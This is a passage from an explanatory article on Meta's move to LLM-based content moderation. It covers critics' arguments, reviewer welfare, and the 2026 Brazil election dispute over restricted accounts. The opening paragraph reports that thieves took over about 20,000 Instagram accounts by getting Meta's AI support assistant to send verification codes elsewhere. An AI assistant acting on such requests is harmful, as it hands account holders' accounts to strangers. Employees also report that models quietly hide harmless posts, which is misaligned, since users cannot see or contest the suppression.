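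Meta's AI support assistant can also be a weak point. Thieves took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to send verification codes to a different email address, according to Social Media Today. Meta said it had fixed the problem. Some of the board's commenters had lost accounts after strangers broke in and used them, and people in that situation need someone to listen to their explanation.

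### Arguments over the change

Protecting reviewers' health is a strong argument for automation, and critics of Meta's plan mostly accept it. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators at one contractor were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta lets reviewers blur images and remove the colour, but an Australian study has raised doubts about how much this helps. A model can screen the worst videos without harm to anyone, a benefit that applies to any language, however few people speak it.

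The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, agrees that the main benefit is sparing moderators from disturbing material, but points out that the people who label training data have to look at similar material. It also quotes a 2025 declaration in which free-expression experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation could erase "linguistic and cultural diversity". EFF is also concerned that automated removal of violent videos can destroy evidence of war crimes, and Human Rights Watch has warned that nobody can tell how much has disappeared. In a region with few journalists, a phone video with a caption in a small language might be the only record of an attack. Removing such videos faster in a crisis protects viewers, but can deprive a later trial of evidence unless the platform keeps a copy.

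EFF recommends that automation help human moderators rather than replace them, and that people decide all appeals. It also recommends regular audits, with particular attention to low-resource languages and conflict zones. As evidence, it cites a leaked figure that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Those were older systems in a notoriously error-prone area, so the figure is a poor guide to how well an LLM would moderate Arabic content today.

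The demand for human appeals is persuasive even without that figure, and meeting it in small languages might be cheap. If a language produces 20 appeals a day and each takes ten minutes, one person could decide them all in under three and a half hours. The difficulty is finding and keeping someone who reads the language, and giving that person more than the 25 seconds per post that many reviewers used to have. Meta would also need a second person to cover days off and decide appeals against the first person's decisions.

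APC argues that Meta treats safety teams in South Asia as an expense, and that people there bear the consequences when online abuse turns into violence. In Pakistan, according to APC, large numbers of abusive Urdu hashtags and posts inciting violence already stay up despite user reports. APC also describes the old system as chronically understaffed and slow to answer appeals.

Its main comparison is with X, which cut much of its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common there, and those for transgender people 62%. But X also restored banned accounts and changed its general attitude to moderation, whereas Meta is replacing reviewers with models and says its Community Standards aren't changing as part of this shift. The comparison shows that weaker enforcement can have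 quick effects, but not whether LLMs will enforce the rules less well than the people they replace. LLMs could easily do better on Urdu hashtags that nobody was removing.

The most specific criticisms come from Meta's own employees, who told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them from other users, and that Meta was moving too fast for the oversight it had. They also said Meta lacked good performance measures, which Meta disputes, citing its tests against human reviewers. The employees are anonymous, and some may fear for their jobs, while Meta has an interest in defending a plan that could save it billions.

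Both sides could be right, since moderation can improve on average while getting worse in Somali. The Oversight Board's co-chairs listed better moderation in low-resource languages among the possible benefits of Meta's plan. They also asked Meta to publish test results of the models' performance in different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would help settle the argument more than another global average would.

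### Brazil's election

In October 2026 Meta promised human review within two hours for a very small group of accounts in Brazil, after an electoral court intervened. The country was about to hold a presidential runoff between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro. On 10 October Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured Bolsonaro. Wallace gives the fullest account of what followed.

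Some of the campaign's evidence was about translation. Meta's automatic translation turned the comment "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!", changing an insult into praise. The Portuguese words for "prisoner" and "president" look similar. Most Brazilian voters would have read the original, so the error is unlikely to have changed many votes, and there is no evidence that Meta's moderation relied on the translation. But the error does show that software can reverse the meaning of a three-word political comment even in Portuguese, which has a vast amount of training text.

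More seriously, the campaign alleged that Meta had limited the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* then reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that the company had restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's. Meta attributed the problems to technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally.

The authorities moved quickly:

- **14 October:** federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into account takedowns.
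- **15 October:** the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. 24 Horas' *Tribunal Superior Electoral de Brasil prohíbe a Meta limitar contenidos de campañas* (2026) describes the order as a ban on limiting the campaigns' content.
- **16 October:** a majority of the court backed the order, according to Morales (2026), in *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta*.
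- **19 October:** the court found Meta's first response insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. By then both campaigns had complained about the platforms, as Público's *El Tribunal Electoral de Brasil da 24 horas a Meta* (2026) reports.
- **21 October:** federal prosecutors filed a civil suit against Meta.
- **23 October:** Santos (2026), in *Meta and X Get 24 Hours to Explain Feeds*, reported that the court had given both companies a day to report on AI and political content.

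Meta told the court it had taken 17 measures, including having a person review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026) reports that the court had ordered this review.

The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta's compliance was incomplete, partly because the company had not explained how its AI handles posts about Lula and Bolsonaro. The office also argued that the errors differed by candidate, which weakened Meta's explanation. United Nations experts also responded to the case, according to The Rio Times' *Meta Election Restrictions in Brazil, 22 Oct* (2026). Lula won on 25 October with 51.8% of valid votes, and by 3 November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

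The staff messages are good evidence that Meta restricted Lula's accounts more, but not that anyone intended it. Technical errors can affect candidates unequally. For example, software that reacts to reports could restrict one candidate more if that candidate's opponents report posts more often. It is also unclear whether an LLM or older software imposed the restrictions, so the case provides little evidence about whether the new models are worse than the old ones. Wallace quotes the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, calling reliance on automated and crowdsourced oversight during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

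Well-known groups elsewhere also got quick attention. On 17 October, Meta's automated protections wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, though its administrators could not access it for several more hours. The Somali news page, which had 90,000 followers, stayed down until the Oversight Board chose its case.

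Brazil's court could impose large daily fines, and Meta had plenty of people who read Portuguese. A two-hour guarantee in another language would require a reader to be available day and night. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes about five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. Six Somali reviewers could barely do this if they did little else, but a single reviewer could not. Even in Brazil, the guarantee covered only the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts, so it did not help ordinary voters whose posts Meta removed by mistake that week.
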